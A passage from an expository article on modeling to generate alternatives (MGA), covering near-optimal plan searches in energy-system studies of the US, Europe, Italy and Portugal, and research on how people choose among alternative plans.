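If a goal is linear in the model's variables, one run of the full model gives its best value exactly. The brackets help when that run takes hours, or when people in a meeting want to try dozens of goals. They cover every linear goal only if the map includes all the decision variables. A map of only national totals cannot bracket the number of turbines near a certain village unless the analyst adds that count to the map.

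The guarantee on the bracket's width does not hold for nonlinear goals. For example, the town council would pay 40 for a swimmable river, which requires pollution of 7 or less. If the lowest pollution is 6.99 in the outer shape and 7.01 in the inner shape, the bracket for that benefit runs from 0 to 40, even though the two shapes almost touch. For some nonlinear goals, finding the best point in either shape is also hard. A goal that nobody can express as a number, such as whether a neighborhood will still feel like home, cannot be calculated at any point.

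### Plans at the extremes

MGA searches often return odd-looking plans, because a solver that minimizes a weighted sum ends up at a corner of the near-optimal set. Plans at the corners tend to use as much or as little of something as the budget allows. In the European test, every plan found by minimizing or maximizing each total spent the full 10 percent allowance.

Pedersen and colleagues object that searches of this kind leave out compromises between technologies. They add that extreme plans may be hard to carry out because a plan on the boundary has little room for changes. If it already costs as much as the limit allows, any overrun puts it over the limit.

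Whether people would want a compromise depends on their goals. A linear goal always has its best value at a corner, so someone who cares only about minimizing land use cannot do better in the middle. People have reason to prefer the middle when harm grows faster than the quantity that causes it. For example, a few turbines on a hillside may bother nobody, but the fiftieth makes people angry. The inner and outer shapes give the weakest guarantees for such nonlinear goals, so people need to see some middle plans as well as the extremes.

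Mixing the extreme plans is a cheap way to produce them. Lau and colleagues, in the work on continuous alternatives, save the capacities of each plan and let users combine them with weights λᵢ that add up to 1:

> minimize f(Σ λᵢzᵢ) subject to Σ λᵢ = 1, λᵢ ≥ 0 and any limits the user adds

Here zᵢ is the i-th saved plan and f is the user's goal. If f is linear and the user adds no limits, the answer is one of the original extreme plans. To find a plan in the interior, the user can set the weights directly or add a limit, such as a cap on gas plants. Lau and colleagues imagine an environmental group that minimizes the farmland lost to renewable energy and a climate group that limits new gas plants. Each group could add the other's demand to its own problem and immediately see what it would have to give up.

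They demonstrated this on a three-zone model of New England's power system, with 200 alternatives and a 10 percent allowance. A laptop computed 50 mixed plans in 0.03 seconds, while each run of the full model took about 600 seconds. Capping gas capacity and repeating 200 searches within the saved plans took about two seconds.

The capacities of a mixed plan are exact, as is any goal that is linear in them. Costs and emissions also depend on how operators run the plants each hour. Mixing the schedules of several plans gives a workable schedule for the mixed plan, but not the cheapest one. When Lau and colleagues ran the 50 mixed plans through the full model, the quick estimates of total cost were about 3 percent too high on average and about 7 percent at most, so the plans cost less than estimated. Emissions estimates were usually within 10 percent, with some outliers, and were slightly too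 low on average, so a group that cares about emissions should run its preferred mix through the full model before agreeing to it.

Lau and colleagues also use mixing to study smaller allowances. A mix of 60 percent of an alternative that costs 10 percent extra and 40 percent of the cheapest plan costs at most 6 percent extra. Mixing finds only some of the plans that a new search with the smaller budget could find, although they describe the two as equivalent. In Stigler's data, a mix of one part of the 10 percent diet and four parts of the optimum meets a 2 percent allowance and still spends 9.87 cents on the original five foods. A direct search at 2 percent reduced that to 9.30 cents.

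How well mixing works also depends on the original search. Turan and colleagues found an affordable Swiss plan with moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas. The closest single plan from the search that began with minimums and maximums had a lot of wind and no solar. But that search's inner shape came within about 0.8 GW of the whole near-optimal set, so some mix of its plans must nearly match the moderate one. Hop, Skip and Jump missed a different plan that combined high levels of gas, wind and solar. Its 200 plans covered so little of the set that mixing them could not recover most of what it had missed.

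## What energy studies have found

The case for MGA rests partly on the claims that many plans cost nearly the same and that some do much better than others on goals the model omits. Much of the evidence for both claims comes from energy planning, where analysts have generated thousands of alternative plans for real countries.

### How the method reached energy planning

Joseph DeCarolis, an engineer at North Carolina State University, introduced MGA to energy studies in a 2011 paper, *Using Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA) to Expand Our Thinking on Energy Futures*. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (Neumann and Brown, 2019) lists his study as a single-region model of US electricity that produced nine plans and allowed up to 25 percent extra cost.

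DeCarolis's group then added MGA to Temoa, an open-source energy system optimization model. Such models choose the power plants, networks and storage that meet demand at least cost. The group released Temoa in 2012 and keeps its code and data online, so outsiders can check the results and run their own searches. In *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)*, DeCarolis, Babaee and colleagues (2019; journal version 2016) describe what they call the first published application of MGA to an energy system optimization model.

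Energy planning has the features that led Brill to propose the method. Power plants and grids are expensive and last for decades, so planners commit money long before they know what fuel will cost or what laws will apply. DeCarolis and colleagues call this deep uncertainty, meaning the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, which model is right, how likely different futures are and how to value the outcomes.

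Cost models also do not capture disputes over where equipment is built. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (Kchaou, Contino and Coppitters, 2025) mentions a solar farm in Nevada that local communities opposed and wind projects in Spain that legal disputes have delayed.

The usual energy study still reports only the cheapest plan for each of a few scenarios, according to the 2025 review by Lombardi and colleagues. A scenario is a story about the future with matching data, and DeCarolis and colleagues warn that a detailed story can make a future seem more likely than it is. They see it as an advantage that an MGA search produces plans without a story.

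### Cutting emissions for 1 or 2 percent more

The Temoa study treated the United States as one region and covered electricity and smaller passenger vehicles from 2015 to 2050. In the cheapest plan without climate policy, coal use stayed about the same. Capping 2050 carbon dioxide emissions at 40 percent below the 2015 level raised the total cost by 0.4 percent, and capping them at 80 percent below raised it by 1.9 percent.

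DeCarolis and colleagues kept the 40 percent cap and searched for other plans, whose total cost could be up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent above the cost without a policy. They generated four plans at each of these limits, or 16 in total.

They tried two versions of Hop, Skip and Jump. The first added 1 to a technology's penalty each time a plan used it. The second added the technology's share of its sector's output, so if coal supplies 42 percent of electricity in the cheapest plan and 10 percent in the next, its penalty is 0.42 in the first search and 0.52 in the second. The first version brought in more technologies, but every plan's 2050 emissions equaled the cap. With the second version, 2050 emissions ranged from 16 to 60 percent of the 2015 level. The group chose to study the second version's plans because some had emissions well below the cap.

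Deep emissions cuts were cheap in this model. With allowances of 1 or 2 percent, the plans cut emissions by 40 to 75 percent. One plan at the 1 percent allowance cut emissions by 63 percent and cost only 0.6 percent more than the cheapest plan under the 40 percent cap. Another, at 5 percent, cut emissions by 84 percent with natural gas, wind, biomass and electric cars. But a larger allowance did not guarantee lower emissions. One plan at 10 percent relied on gas for nearly 60 percent of electricity and only just met the cap.

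The short list of 16 plans could have misled readers into thinking that solar power was expensive and marginal. Solar panels appeared in only two of the plans, both at the 10 percent allowance, and supplied at most 9 percent of electricity. When the group ran one more search at the 2 percent allowance, with no penalty on solar power or plug-in cars, solar supplied 18 percent. That figure also depends on an assumption, because the plan reached the model's limit on how fast solar capacity could grow.

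DeCarolis and colleagues emphasized the method more than these numbers because their data were simple. The model divided each day into four periods and ignored the seasons, which matters a lot for wind and solar power.

More detailed models also have many different plans near the optimum. The 2025 review by Lombardi and colleagues compares six studies of European countries, the whole of Europe and the western United States. In plans allowed to cost 2 percent more than the cheapest, wind capacity could change by up to 47 percent of the cheapest plan's total renewable capacity, and solar capacity by up to 68 percent. These are the largest changes in any of the studies, so the possible changes in a particular country may be smaller.

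### What Europe's power system can do without

Neumann and Brown asked which features a European power system needs at each level of extra cost. Their model divides the continent into 100 areas and tracks supply and demand over a year in two-hour steps. It sets the capacity of wind, solar, gas, storage and transmission but keeps existing hydropower fixed.

They found the minimum and maximum of eight quantities, such as total onshore wind and total hydrogen storage, instead of using Hop, Skip and Jump. They repeated this for eight allowances from 0.5 to 10 percent and for emissions cuts of 80, 95 and 100 percent, which gave 384 plans. They ran another 1,584 searches to minimize and maximize quantities in single countries. The whole set took about 11 months of computing time.

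Because they minimized each quantity directly, their must-haves are more reliable than ones read off a sample of plans.

The cheapest system with no emissions costs €246 billion a year. Offshore wind supplies 55 percent of its electricity, onshore wind 24 percent and solar 16 percent. The table shows how much extra the system must cost before it can do without each feature:

| Feature | Smallest tested allowance at which a plan can omit it | Extra cost a year |
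|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 4% | €10 billion |
| Offshore wind | 7.5% | €18 billion |
| Solar panels | 10% | €25 billion |
| Both kinds of wind | More than 10% | More than €25 billion |
| Hydrogen storage | More than 10% | More than €25 billion |
| New transmission lines | More than 10% | More than €25 billion |

What counts as a must-have therefore depends on the allowance. Onshore wind would count as essential to a clean European power system at an allowance of 3 percent, but as optional at 4 percent. Raising the allowance can only remove must-haves, so a study with a small allowance will tend to report more of them.

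Eliminating a technology is much more expensive than reducing it. A 1 percent allowance is enough to cut solar capacity by a third, but eliminating it takes the full 10 percent. An allowance of only 0.5 percent lets onshore wind capacity vary by about 200 gigawatts (GW) in either direction. Some of the most useful choices may therefore be about how much to build, such as whether a region gets 50 turbines or 80.

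The emissions target also changes the must-haves. With an 80 percent cut in emissions, a system that costs 2 percent more than the cheapest needs no new transmission lines, but with a 100 percent cut, even one that costs 10 percent more needs some. Hydrogen storage becomes essential once gas plants are no longer available to supply power in bad weather.

In the national searches, with a 95 percent emissions cut, any one country could give up any one generation or storage technology and Europe's total cost would stay within 5 percent of the optimum, though neighboring countries would have to make up the difference. This is encouraging for governments that face local opposition to a technology. Neumann and Brown tested one country and one technology at a time, so the result doesn't show that several countries could give up the same technology together.

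### Where to put wind farms in Italy

In *Policy Decision Support for Renewables Deployment through Spatially Explicit Practically Optimal Alternatives*, Lombardi, Pickering and colleagues (2020) modeled a carbon-free Italian power system for 2050 to study how much equipment there would be and where it would go. The model's 20 regions match the political units that control local renewable energy rules.

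The cheapest plan adds 144.5 GW of solar panels, 59.6 GW of onshore wind and 17.6 GW of offshore wind. It also raises Sardinia's share of Italy's wind capacity from 11 percent today to 19.5 percent, though the island has 2.7 percent of the population. One enlarged power line, between Sicily and the southern mainland, would run at only 26 percent of its capacity on average.

The method in the study, SPORES ("spatially explicit practically optimal results"), looks for plans that differ in location as well as technology. It has a separate decision variable for each technology in each region, such as onshore wind in Sardinia. After every plan, each of these variables gets a larger penalty:

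> new penalty = old penalty + (capacity in the plan ÷ largest capacity possible there)

The next search minimizes the sum of all capacities, each multiplied by its penalty, within the cost limit. Suppose Sardinia and Tuscany each have room for 10 GW of wind, and the last plan put 9 GW in Sardinia and 1 GW in Tuscany. The penalty rises by 0.9 for Sardinia and 0.1 for Tuscany, which steers the next search away from Sardinia. A method that only counted uses would raise both penalties by 1. In a fully renewable Italy, most regions have at least some of every technology, so that method would raise most penalties equally and do little to steer the search.

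Lombardi and colleagues added searches that directly minimized particular technologies, because penalties alone may not eliminate a technology. They generated 178 plans at each allowance of 5, 10 and 20 percent.

They then scored the plans on goals that the model omits. One was the largest share of national wind capacity in any region. Another was the average use of the least-used line between Italy's electricity market zones, since people are less likely to accept a new line that stands mostly idle. Many plans did badly on at least one of them. Only 11 of the 178 plans at 5 percent spread wind more evenly than the cheapest plan and also used every line at 30 percent of capacity or more. At 10 percent, 22 plans did, and at 20 percent, 54. The best of these plans were much better than the cheapest plan:

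| Plan | Largest regional share of wind | Use of the least-used line |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 19.5% | 26.1% |
| Most even wind, 5% allowance | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Most even wind, 10% allowance | 12.1% | 35.9% |
| Most even wind, 20% allowance | 11.4% | 46.1% |
| Best-used lines, 5% allowance | 14.3% | 33.9% |
| Best-used lines, 10% allowance | 13.4% | 42.4% |
| Best-used lines, 20% allowance | 15.1% | 59.3% |

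Italy could nearly halve the largest regional share of wind for at most 5 percent extra cost. That is a substantial gain on an issue that causes disputes, and the plan also uses power lines better.

The table also indicates that the searches were incomplete. Any plan that costs at most 5 percent extra is also within the 10 and 20 percent allowances, so the plan with a share of 10.2 percent was available at all three. The searches at 10 and 20 percent did not find that plan or any other as even. Because a sample of plans may miss better ones, its score is a lower limit on what is possible.

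Once somebody has named the goal, an analyst can look for that plan directly. If x is the wind capacity in a region and s is the largest share that people will accept, the model needs one more constraint for each region:

> x ≤ s × (total wind capacity in all regions)

For a fixed s this is linear, so the same solver can handle it. The analyst lowers s step by step until no plan meets the cost limit. Scoring a varied list of plans works well for showing that concentration is avoidable, but a targeted search is better for measuring how far it can be reduced.

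The plan that spread wind most evenly at the 10 percent allowance needed less than a third of the new transmission capacity in the cheapest plan, but it had 86 percent more offshore wind, which lacks political support in Italy. Another plan at the same allowance had no new offshore wind and still held the largest regional share to 13.2 percent. It added 24 percent more onshore wind, 18 percent more solar capacity and 85 percent more battery capacity than the cheapest plan. A government could choose between these two plans based on whether it expected more opposition to offshore or onshore wind.

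At a 10 percent allowance, avoiding 4 GW of new bioenergy plants required 36 to 45 GW of extra renewable capacity and about 6 GW of extra storage. Bioenergy plants can run on a windless night, so a small amount of their capacity replaces a lot of wind and solar capacity.

### Fairness between regions

The largest regional share describes only one region. To cover all of them, Neumann and Brown calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for income inequality, from each region's share of electricity generation and demand.

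The calculation starts by ordering the regions from those that generate least relative to their demand to those that generate most. A curve plots their cumulative share of generation against their cumulative share of demand. If every region generates as much as it uses, the curve is a straight diagonal line. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal, so it is 0 in that case. For two regions with equal demand, it is 0.25 if one generates three-quarters of the electricity and 0.5 if one generates all of it.

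In the European model, the cheapest plan became less equal as the emissions target became stricter, because wind farms cluster along windy coasts. Plans with fewer new transmission lines were considerably more equal for a limited extra cost, since regions that cannot import much power have to generate their own. Plans with less storage tended to be less equal. None of the searches optimized for equality, and Neumann and Brown point out that more equal plans may exist within the same cost limit.

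Jan-Philipp Sasse and Evelina Trutnevyte had already studied this trade-off in Switzerland in 2019. Neumann and Brown report that Sasse and Trutnevyte generated 2,000 plans at up to 20 percent extra cost for a model with 2,258 locations, and found that solar panels were key to an even distribution. Sunshine varies less from place to place than wind does, so moving a solar panel usually reduces output less than moving a wind turbine.

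Whether a plan with a low Gini coefficient is fair depends on how people see power plants. Neumann and Brown cite surveys in which people preferred an equal distribution. But a region may want more than its share of wind farms for the jobs and taxes, and a dense city may have no room to generate what it uses. Both cases raise the coefficient and so count as unfair. Scoring plans after the model has produced them at least lets people replace the measure without running the model again.

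Fairness between countries can also be costly. In *Using Modeling All Alternatives to explore 55% decarbonization scenarios*, Pedersen, Andersen and colleagues (2023) studied how European countries could share a 55 to 75 percent cut in electricity emissions from 1990 levels. Only very specific ways of sharing the cut reached the lowest total cost, and most cost at least 5 percent more.

What is true of "most" plans is a weak guide here, because plans drawn evenly from the set often lie near the cost limit. In the triangle of potato-and-bean diets, only a quarter of evenly drawn diets use less than half of the allowance. In a cone-shaped set with ten dimensions, fewer than one plan in a thousand would. Negotiators will choose an arrangement deliberately, so the finding that few arrangements reach the minimum is more useful to them.

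### Why must-haves differ between studies

Lombardi and colleagues found that solar panels are a must-have in Italy even with a 20 percent allowance, whereas Europe as a whole can do without them at 10 percent. Onshore wind was in every Italian plan at 5 percent but not at 10. The difference between Italy and Europe is unsurprising because Italy is sunny and far from the North Sea, but it means that Europe's must-haves are a poor guide to what any one country needs.

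Two models of the same region can also disagree. Hajikazemi and Steinke found that Europe needs at least 236 GW of onshore wind at a 5 percent allowance. In Neumann and Brown's zero-emission system, a 4 percent allowance is enough to eliminate onshore wind. Both studies minimized onshore wind directly, so the disagreement comes from the models' different assumptions, not from a poor search.

The contrast is even sharper in the United States. Aditya Sinha and colleagues returned to Temoa in a 2024 study, *Diverse Decarbonization Pathways Under Near Cost-Optimal Futures*. This time the model covered the whole energy system and had to reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The allowance was 1 percent, and the researchers ran the model 1,100 times, each time favoring or penalizing different technologies. NC State's *Study Outlines Cost-Effective Paths to Eliminating Greenhouse Gas Production*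 sorts the results into four groups:

| Result in the 1,100 plans | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Grew in every plan | Solar, wind and grid storage |
| Disappeared or shrank greatly | Coal power without carbon capture, and oil in transport |
| Ranged from nothing to widespread use | Hydrogen in transport and industry, and capture of carbon dioxide from the air |
| Absent from most plans but large in the rest | Synthetic fuels, and coal power with carbon capture |

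No plan at a 1 percent allowance included solar power in the earlier Temoa study, but it grew in all 1,100 plans at the same allowance in this one. Both studies modeled the same country with the same software, but their emissions targets, scope and data differed. A list of technologies to avoid based on the earlier plans would have wrongly included solar power.

According to NC State, Jeremiah Johnson, a co-author of the 2024 study, recommends removing barriers to the technologies that always grew, planning an orderly and just transition away from those that shrank, and funding research on the rest. This advice seems sensible because it matches how firm each result is. But a 1 percent allowance is strict, and appearing in 1,100 plans doesn't prove that a technology is unavoidable, given how much the searches tested by Turan and colleagues missed. Minimizing solar, wind and storage directly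 would show whether they are unavoidable in this model.

Changing the data within a single study can also remove a must-have. In Italy, bioenergy was essential with 5 percent extra cost allowed, but it became avoidable when Lombardi and colleagues assumed cheaper renewables and batteries. The weather year they chose had the largest effect on their plans. A system that could also cope with the weather of 1989, the worst year for wind and sun in their data, needed more renewable and battery capacity.

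*Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems*, the 2023 follow-up to the European study, estimates how likely a design is to stay near-optimal when technology costs change, which gives a better idea of how firm a must-have is.

An analyst must also decide which optimum to measure the allowance from. Kchaou and colleagues studied how Belgium could import hydrogen made in Morocco with wind and solar power. A ship or pipeline can carry the hydrogen itself, or a plant can first convert it into ammonia, methane or methanol. They used a 10 percent allowance to map the near-optimal set for each option.

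For three of the four carriers, the only must-have was electrolyzers, which make hydrogen from water. Wind, solar, batteries and hydrogen storage could each fall to zero, but wind and solar could not both do so because the Moroccan site has no grid connection. Methanol also required at least 12 gigawatts of solar panels and 16 gigawatt-hours of hydrogen storage, because a methanol plant must run continuously.

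Kchaou and colleagues gave each carrier its own cost allowance, measured from the cheapest plan using that carrier. Hydrogen by pipeline costs €91 per megawatt-hour, while the cheapest option with a different carrier, ammonia by ship, costs €180. A single 10 percent allowance for all the options would set the limit at about €100, which would exclude every ammonia, methane and methanol plan and make carrying hydrogen in its own form a must-have. Separate allowances make sense if Belgium has other reasons to want ammonia, such as existing ports and decades of experience in handling it, but they don't show that ammonia is nearly as cheap as hydrogen by pipeline.

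### Decisions that limit later ones

A list of optional technologies can overstate how much freedom planners have, because choosing one often rules out others. Kchaou and colleagues grouped their roughly one million plans by similarity. They then used a decision tree, which sorts plans into groups through a series of questions such as whether wind capacity is high or low, to show which choices matter most.

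For the carriers other than hydrogen, wind capacity mattered most. Committing to large wind farms in Morocco before choosing a carrier leaves ammonia and methane available but rules out every near-optimal methanol plan. If the plan instead has little wind and a lot of battery and hydrogen storage, methanol is the only one of the three that remains.

Real projects also have to begin before anyone knows future prices. Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, studied an industrial energy system in Germany with uncertain prices for energy and carbon dioxide permits. They judged each pathway, or sequence of investments, by its regret in each possible future:

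> regret = (cost of the pathway in that future − least possible cost in that future) ÷ least possible cost in that future

Suppose a factory invests expecting gas to be cheap, but gas becomes expensive and the factory's energy costs €130 million. If that energy would have cost €100 million with the best investments for expensive gas, the regret is 30 percent.

The pathway with the smallest worst-case regret never cost more than 2.2 percent above the best possible result. Pathways optimal for one future had regrets of up to 30.9 percent in others. For this factory system, relying on a single forecast therefore risked a much larger cost increase than the usual MGA allowance permits.

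Schricker and colleagues then looked for every pathway that stays within a chosen regret r in all the futures:

> cost of the pathway in future ω ≤ (1 + r) × least cost in future ω, for every ω

This is the usual cost limit, applied to each future separately. The investments are the same in every future, but the factory can operate its equipment differently once prices are known. A must-have among these pathways is more reliable than one from a single forecast because it holds in every future the analyst included, though it can still fail in others.

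At a regret limit of 3.5 percent, the ranges of possible capacity were already about 60 percent as wide, on average, as at 10 percent. Increasing the limit from 2.2 to 3.5 percent therefore adds more choice than an equal increase at higher limits.

But much of the width of these ranges came from surplus capacity, extra equipment that the factory hardly uses. A range of 0 to 50 megawatts of batteries may mean only that the budget is large enough to buy batteries the factory doesn't need. Surplus capacity raises only the top of a range, so it doesn't affect must-haves, but it may inflate claims about how much of a technology a system could use.

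Surplus equipment bought early also restricted later choices more than equipment the factory used, probably because idle equipment uses up part of the permitted extra cost without saving money elsewhere. Planners who want to keep their options open should therefore be wary of buying extra capacity just in case.

Earlier MGA studies mostly left out these questions of timing. Schricker and colleagues note that the 2024 US study explored totals over the whole period to 2050, but not when to build. A must-have in such a study might be urgent or might safely wait until the 2040s.

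### Effects on real decisions

Studies provide good evidence that energy models have many affordable plans, some of them much better on goals such as regional balance, but far less evidence that showing such plans to decision-makers has changed what anyone builds. The 2025 review by Lombardi and colleagues covers the field's methods and mentions pilot exercises with stakeholders, but it names no power plant, transmission line or policy that officials chose because of an MGA study. It calls for larger and more varied field trials.

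Trutnevyte's British study is not such a case, because no one had chosen the country's real system from a list of near-optimal plans.

The review suggests that uptake has been slow partly because many decision-makers do not realize how fragile a cheapest plan can be, searching for alternatives takes far more computing than a single model run, and stakeholders ask for simple results when the method may produce hundreds of plans. The number of MGA studies has grown quickly in recent years, and faster algorithms have reduced the computing problem. Neither development shows whether a council or ministry would choose better with several plans than with a single recommendation.

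## Whether people choose better from a few different plans

Brill's case for showing people several plans assumes that they can recognize a better one when they see it. A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the town council compares plan A, which displaces 40 households, with one other plan of similar cost. The model has no data on households, so the other plan is as likely to displace d more households than A as d fewer. If the council picks the better plan with probability p, the average number of displaced households is

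> ½(40 − pd) + ½(40 + (1 − p)d) = 40 − (2p − 1)d/2

The first term covers the case where the other plan is better than A, and the second covers the case where it is worse.

| How often the council picks the better plan | Other plan is a near-copy of A (d = 1) | Other plan is very different (d = 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 39.5 | 21 |
| Three times in four | 39.75 | 30.5 |
| Half the time | 40 | 40 |
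| One time in four | 40.25 | 49.5 |

A council that guesses gains nothing from seeing different plans, and a council that tends to misjudge plans does much worse with different plans than with near-copies. Different plans are probably also easier to judge correctly, since a difference of 38 households is easier to notice than a difference of one. But the benefit still depends on people's judgment, so it needs to be tested with people.

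### The 1990 experiment

Brill and colleagues, working with the psychologist John Flach, compared people who saw a few different alternatives with people who saw a set of similar ones, as a sensitivity analysis might produce. They concluded that a person and a model together make better decisions when the alternatives differ. The paper's abstract is evidence that different alternatives help, but it does not give the task, the number of subjects, the measure of a good decision or the size of the advantage, so readers can't judge from it how important the effect is.

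The experiment was also limited to comparing different plans with similar ones. It did not test either against a single recommendation, which is what most energy studies offer. A council might do better with one well-explained plan than with five maps and an hour to study them.

Hopkins (1984), in *Evaluation of Methods for Exploring Ill-Defined Problems*, complained that claims for methods like MGA often rested on analogies with optimization, and called for experiments that test the method and its user together. In the design Hopkins favored, each subject applies one method to one problem, and outside judges rate the solutions. Subjects don't try a second method on the same problem because what they learned on the first attempt would help them do better on the second.

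Choosing judges for such an experiment is difficult because analysts use MGA when nobody has an agreed measure of a good plan. A panel of engineers might rate the town's sewage plans differently from a panel of riverfront tenants. An experimenter can avoid this by giving subjects a hidden goal with a known score, but the problem then lacks the vagueness that makes MGA useful.

### From hundreds of plans to a short list

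The experiment used a few alternatives, but current searches produce hundreds. Willis and Petraglia were already worried about overloading decision-makers in 1987. They cited a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, who noted that people can hold about seven digits in immediate memory and use about seven categories when they judge something by itself.

These limits do not directly set how many plans a council can compare, because its members can spread maps on a table and keep going back to them. Miller also concluded, more relevantly, that people judge each attribute less accurately when they judge more of them at once. Even two plans can be hard to compare if they differ in cost, pollution, sites and sewer routes.

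Willis and Petraglia demonstrated one way to shorten a list, using Stigler's foods and a 10 percent cost allowance:

1. Generate 18 diets with random objectives.
2. Sort the 18 foods that appear in them into seven groups: vegetables, grains, legumes, starches, sweeteners, dairy and fats.
3. Describe each diet by the money it spends on each group, which gives seven numbers.
4. Divide the diets into six clusters, so that each diet belongs to the cluster whose center is closest. The center is the average of the diets in the cluster.
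5. Show people one diet from each cluster, the one nearest the center.

The largest cluster contained nine diets, and the others contained four, two, one, one and one. All six diets on the final list include flour, cabbage and spinach, but one also has 6.55 cents' worth of navy beans, another has 3.54 cents' worth of cheddar, and a third has 4.24 cents' worth of evaporated milk.

The computer did the clustering, but the analysts had already influenced the result by grouping the foods. Two of the 18 diets show how much this matters:

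| Cents a day | Cheddar diet | Evaporated-milk diet |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 5.64 | 5.09 |
| Cheddar cheese | 3.68 | none |
| Evaporated milk | none | 4.32 |
| Cabbage and spinach | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| Dried lima beans | 0.98 | none |
| Sugar | none | 0.94 |

If each food counts separately, the Euclidean distance between these diets is 5.86 cents. If cheese and milk are grouped as "dairy," the distance is only 1.60 cents. The two diets are then likely to fall into the same cluster, in which case the eater will see at most one of them. This would matter to someone who can't digest milk sugar, because cheddar contains very little of it.

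Willis and Petraglia used the grouping because they thought 18 foods were too many attributes for sorting 18 diets. They chose the number of diets arbitrarily, for illustration. They also chose to show the diet nearest the center, which favors typical diets over unusual ones. An analyst who wanted to surprise people could instead show the diet farthest from all the other centers.

They repeat a warning from an earlier review of MGA that an analyst who picks the plans by eye may pick according to personal taste. Clustering makes this less likely, but it moves the analyst's influence to an earlier step, such as grouping the foods, which few council members would think to ask about.

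Decision trees shorten the list by presenting choices instead of plans. Baader and colleagues reduced the 441 plans for a fossil-free Europe to three choices. The most important is how much bioenergy to use. If Europe uses little, both heating and transport must run almost entirely on electricity. If it uses a lot, the next choice is how much storage to build. A lot of storage lets countries import less electricity, but requires fully electric transport and mostly electric heating. With little storage, imports are medium to high, and the third choice is how much heating to electrify.

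Baader and colleagues think statements of the form "to avoid A you must accept B" keep discussions realistic. But their tree covers only the five outputs they chose: heating, transport, bioenergy, imports and storage. Wind farm location is not one of them, so a government cannot learn from the tree that a choice about bioenergy might affect which regions get the turbines.

An analyst can also remove any plan that is worse than another across all the decision variables, as van de Laar (2025) proposed in *Dominance-Aware Generation of Near-Optimal Alternatives in Energy System Models*. If less equipment is better, this removes a plan that needs more of everything than some other plan does. It would keep the town's plan B, which builds nothing on the riverfront, even though plan A does better on both modeled objectives. In a simplified investment model, van de Laar's method produced more plans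 that passed this test than existing MGA methods did. The rule helps remove plans with idle equipment, but the analyst has to decide whether having more or less of something is worse. A region that wants wind farms for the jobs, for example, would not agree that fewer turbines are better.

### Learning from the plans people pick

All these methods shorten a list after the search has finished. If the search missed the kind of plan people want, shortening the list won't help. Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, proposed using people's reactions to a first set of plans to guide a second search:

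1. Generate a first set of near-optimal plans.
2. Let people explore the set, for example on a website, and pick their favorites.
3. Take the five plans that people picked most often. For each one, find the features that differ from the average of the whole set by more than 15 percent. Treat unusually large capacities as wanted and unusually small ones as unwanted.
4. Search again for plans that have more of the wanted features, less of the unwanted ones, and as little as possible in common with earlier plans.
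5. Show people the new set.

If the average plan has 10 gigawatts of offshore wind and a favorite has 12, the method treats offshore wind as wanted. The second search then solves

> minimize a Σ wₖxₖ + b × (unwanted capacity) − c × (wanted capacity)

within the same cost limit. The first term is the SPORES penalty, with a weight wₖ on each capacity that earlier plans used. The numbers a, b and c set the balance between variety and people's preferences.

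People do not have to explain their choices, which is useful when an official has goals they will not state in public. But a choice does not show which features of the plan made people like it. If a buyer picks a diet for its cheese and that diet also contains a lot of cabbage, the second search will look for more of both. Asking people to pick several favorites would help, since a feature they care about should appear in more than one of them.

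People can also pick only from the plans the first search found, so if it missed a kind of plan, nothing directs the second search toward it.

### What invented preferences can test

Lombardi and Pfenninger tested the method on a carbon-neutral energy system for Portugal, with a 10 percent allowance and 18 regions for wind and solar power. The test had no human participants. After interviewing people in Portugal for another project, the researchers invented five preferences: low energy imports, wind farms spread across regions, little new infrastructure, little reliance on large centrally planned projects, and little hydrogen. For each preference, they took the tenth of the first set's 260 plans that met it best and picked one at random to represent people's favorite.

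The second search produced 270 plans, 45 for each of the five favorites and 45 that combined the features of all five where these did not conflict. The share of plans that matched a preference rose for four of the five, most clearly for less hydrogen and fewer centrally planned projects.

It fell when the preference was for little new infrastructure. The method expresses every preference as more or less of some technology, and pushing technologies to extremes tends to require more equipment overall. Lowering the threshold in step 3 from 15 to 10 percent nearly removed this problem because the search then balanced more features at once, but the lower threshold also produced fewer plans that avoided central planning.

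To find compromises, Lombardi and Pfenninger then scored every plan on each of the five preferences, added the scores with equal weights, and counted the plans that came within 25 percent of the best total. About 1 percent of the first set did (roughly three plans), compared with about 18 percent of the second (49 plans). In the first set, the compromise plan that spread wind farms most evenly still put most of them in two regions. The second set had a plan that spread them much more evenly and did about as well on the other preferences.

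The second search built on the first, so the method used about twice as much computing as the ordinary search it was compared with. The extra computing is unlikely to explain the result, because another 270 ordinary plans would add only about three compromises if they contained them at the same rate.

Because the preferences in this test were invented, the researchers could check whether the second search had served them. Nobody could check this with real people, whose goals are partly hidden. The Portuguese test is therefore good evidence that the method can recover a goal from a single plan that satisfies it. It doesn't test how likely real people are to pick a plan that satisfies their goals, which is the probability p in the council's case, or whether they would accept the compromises. Lombardi and Pfenninger call their method "an enabler but not a guarantee" of consensus and want experts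 in public participation to run the discussions.

### Two studies with real people on one campus

In a 2025 study in *Applied Energy*, Katharina Esser and colleagues involved stakeholders in building an energy model of Ruhr University Bochum, which must replace its gas-fired heating by 2045. They did this mainly to make the model represent the campus and its decisions correctly. Bergup and colleagues, who reused the model, report that the stakeholders' interests did not guide the methods that generated the alternatives, and that the stakeholders still found the large set of plans hard to interpret.

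That is why Bergup and colleagues used people's goals to steer their own search. Their study had three phases.

The researchers interviewed 16 people about what mattered to them. The group included university managers, building and energy staff, students, employees, energy experts, and people from utility companies, a climate group and the state agency that owns the buildings. The researchers turned the answers into 11 measures, such as running costs, investment costs, land use, exposure to changing energy prices, space taken up on campus and truck deliveries.

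**A search based on those goals.** For most measures, the researchers identified the technologies that raise it most and those that raise it least. They then searched for plans with as much or as little of each group as possible. For example, the technologies that matter for truck deliveries are wood-pellet boilers and a plant that burns biological waste. The researchers used five cost allowances from 1 to 30 percent and also ran an ordinary search for comparison. This produced 691 plans, including the cheapest.

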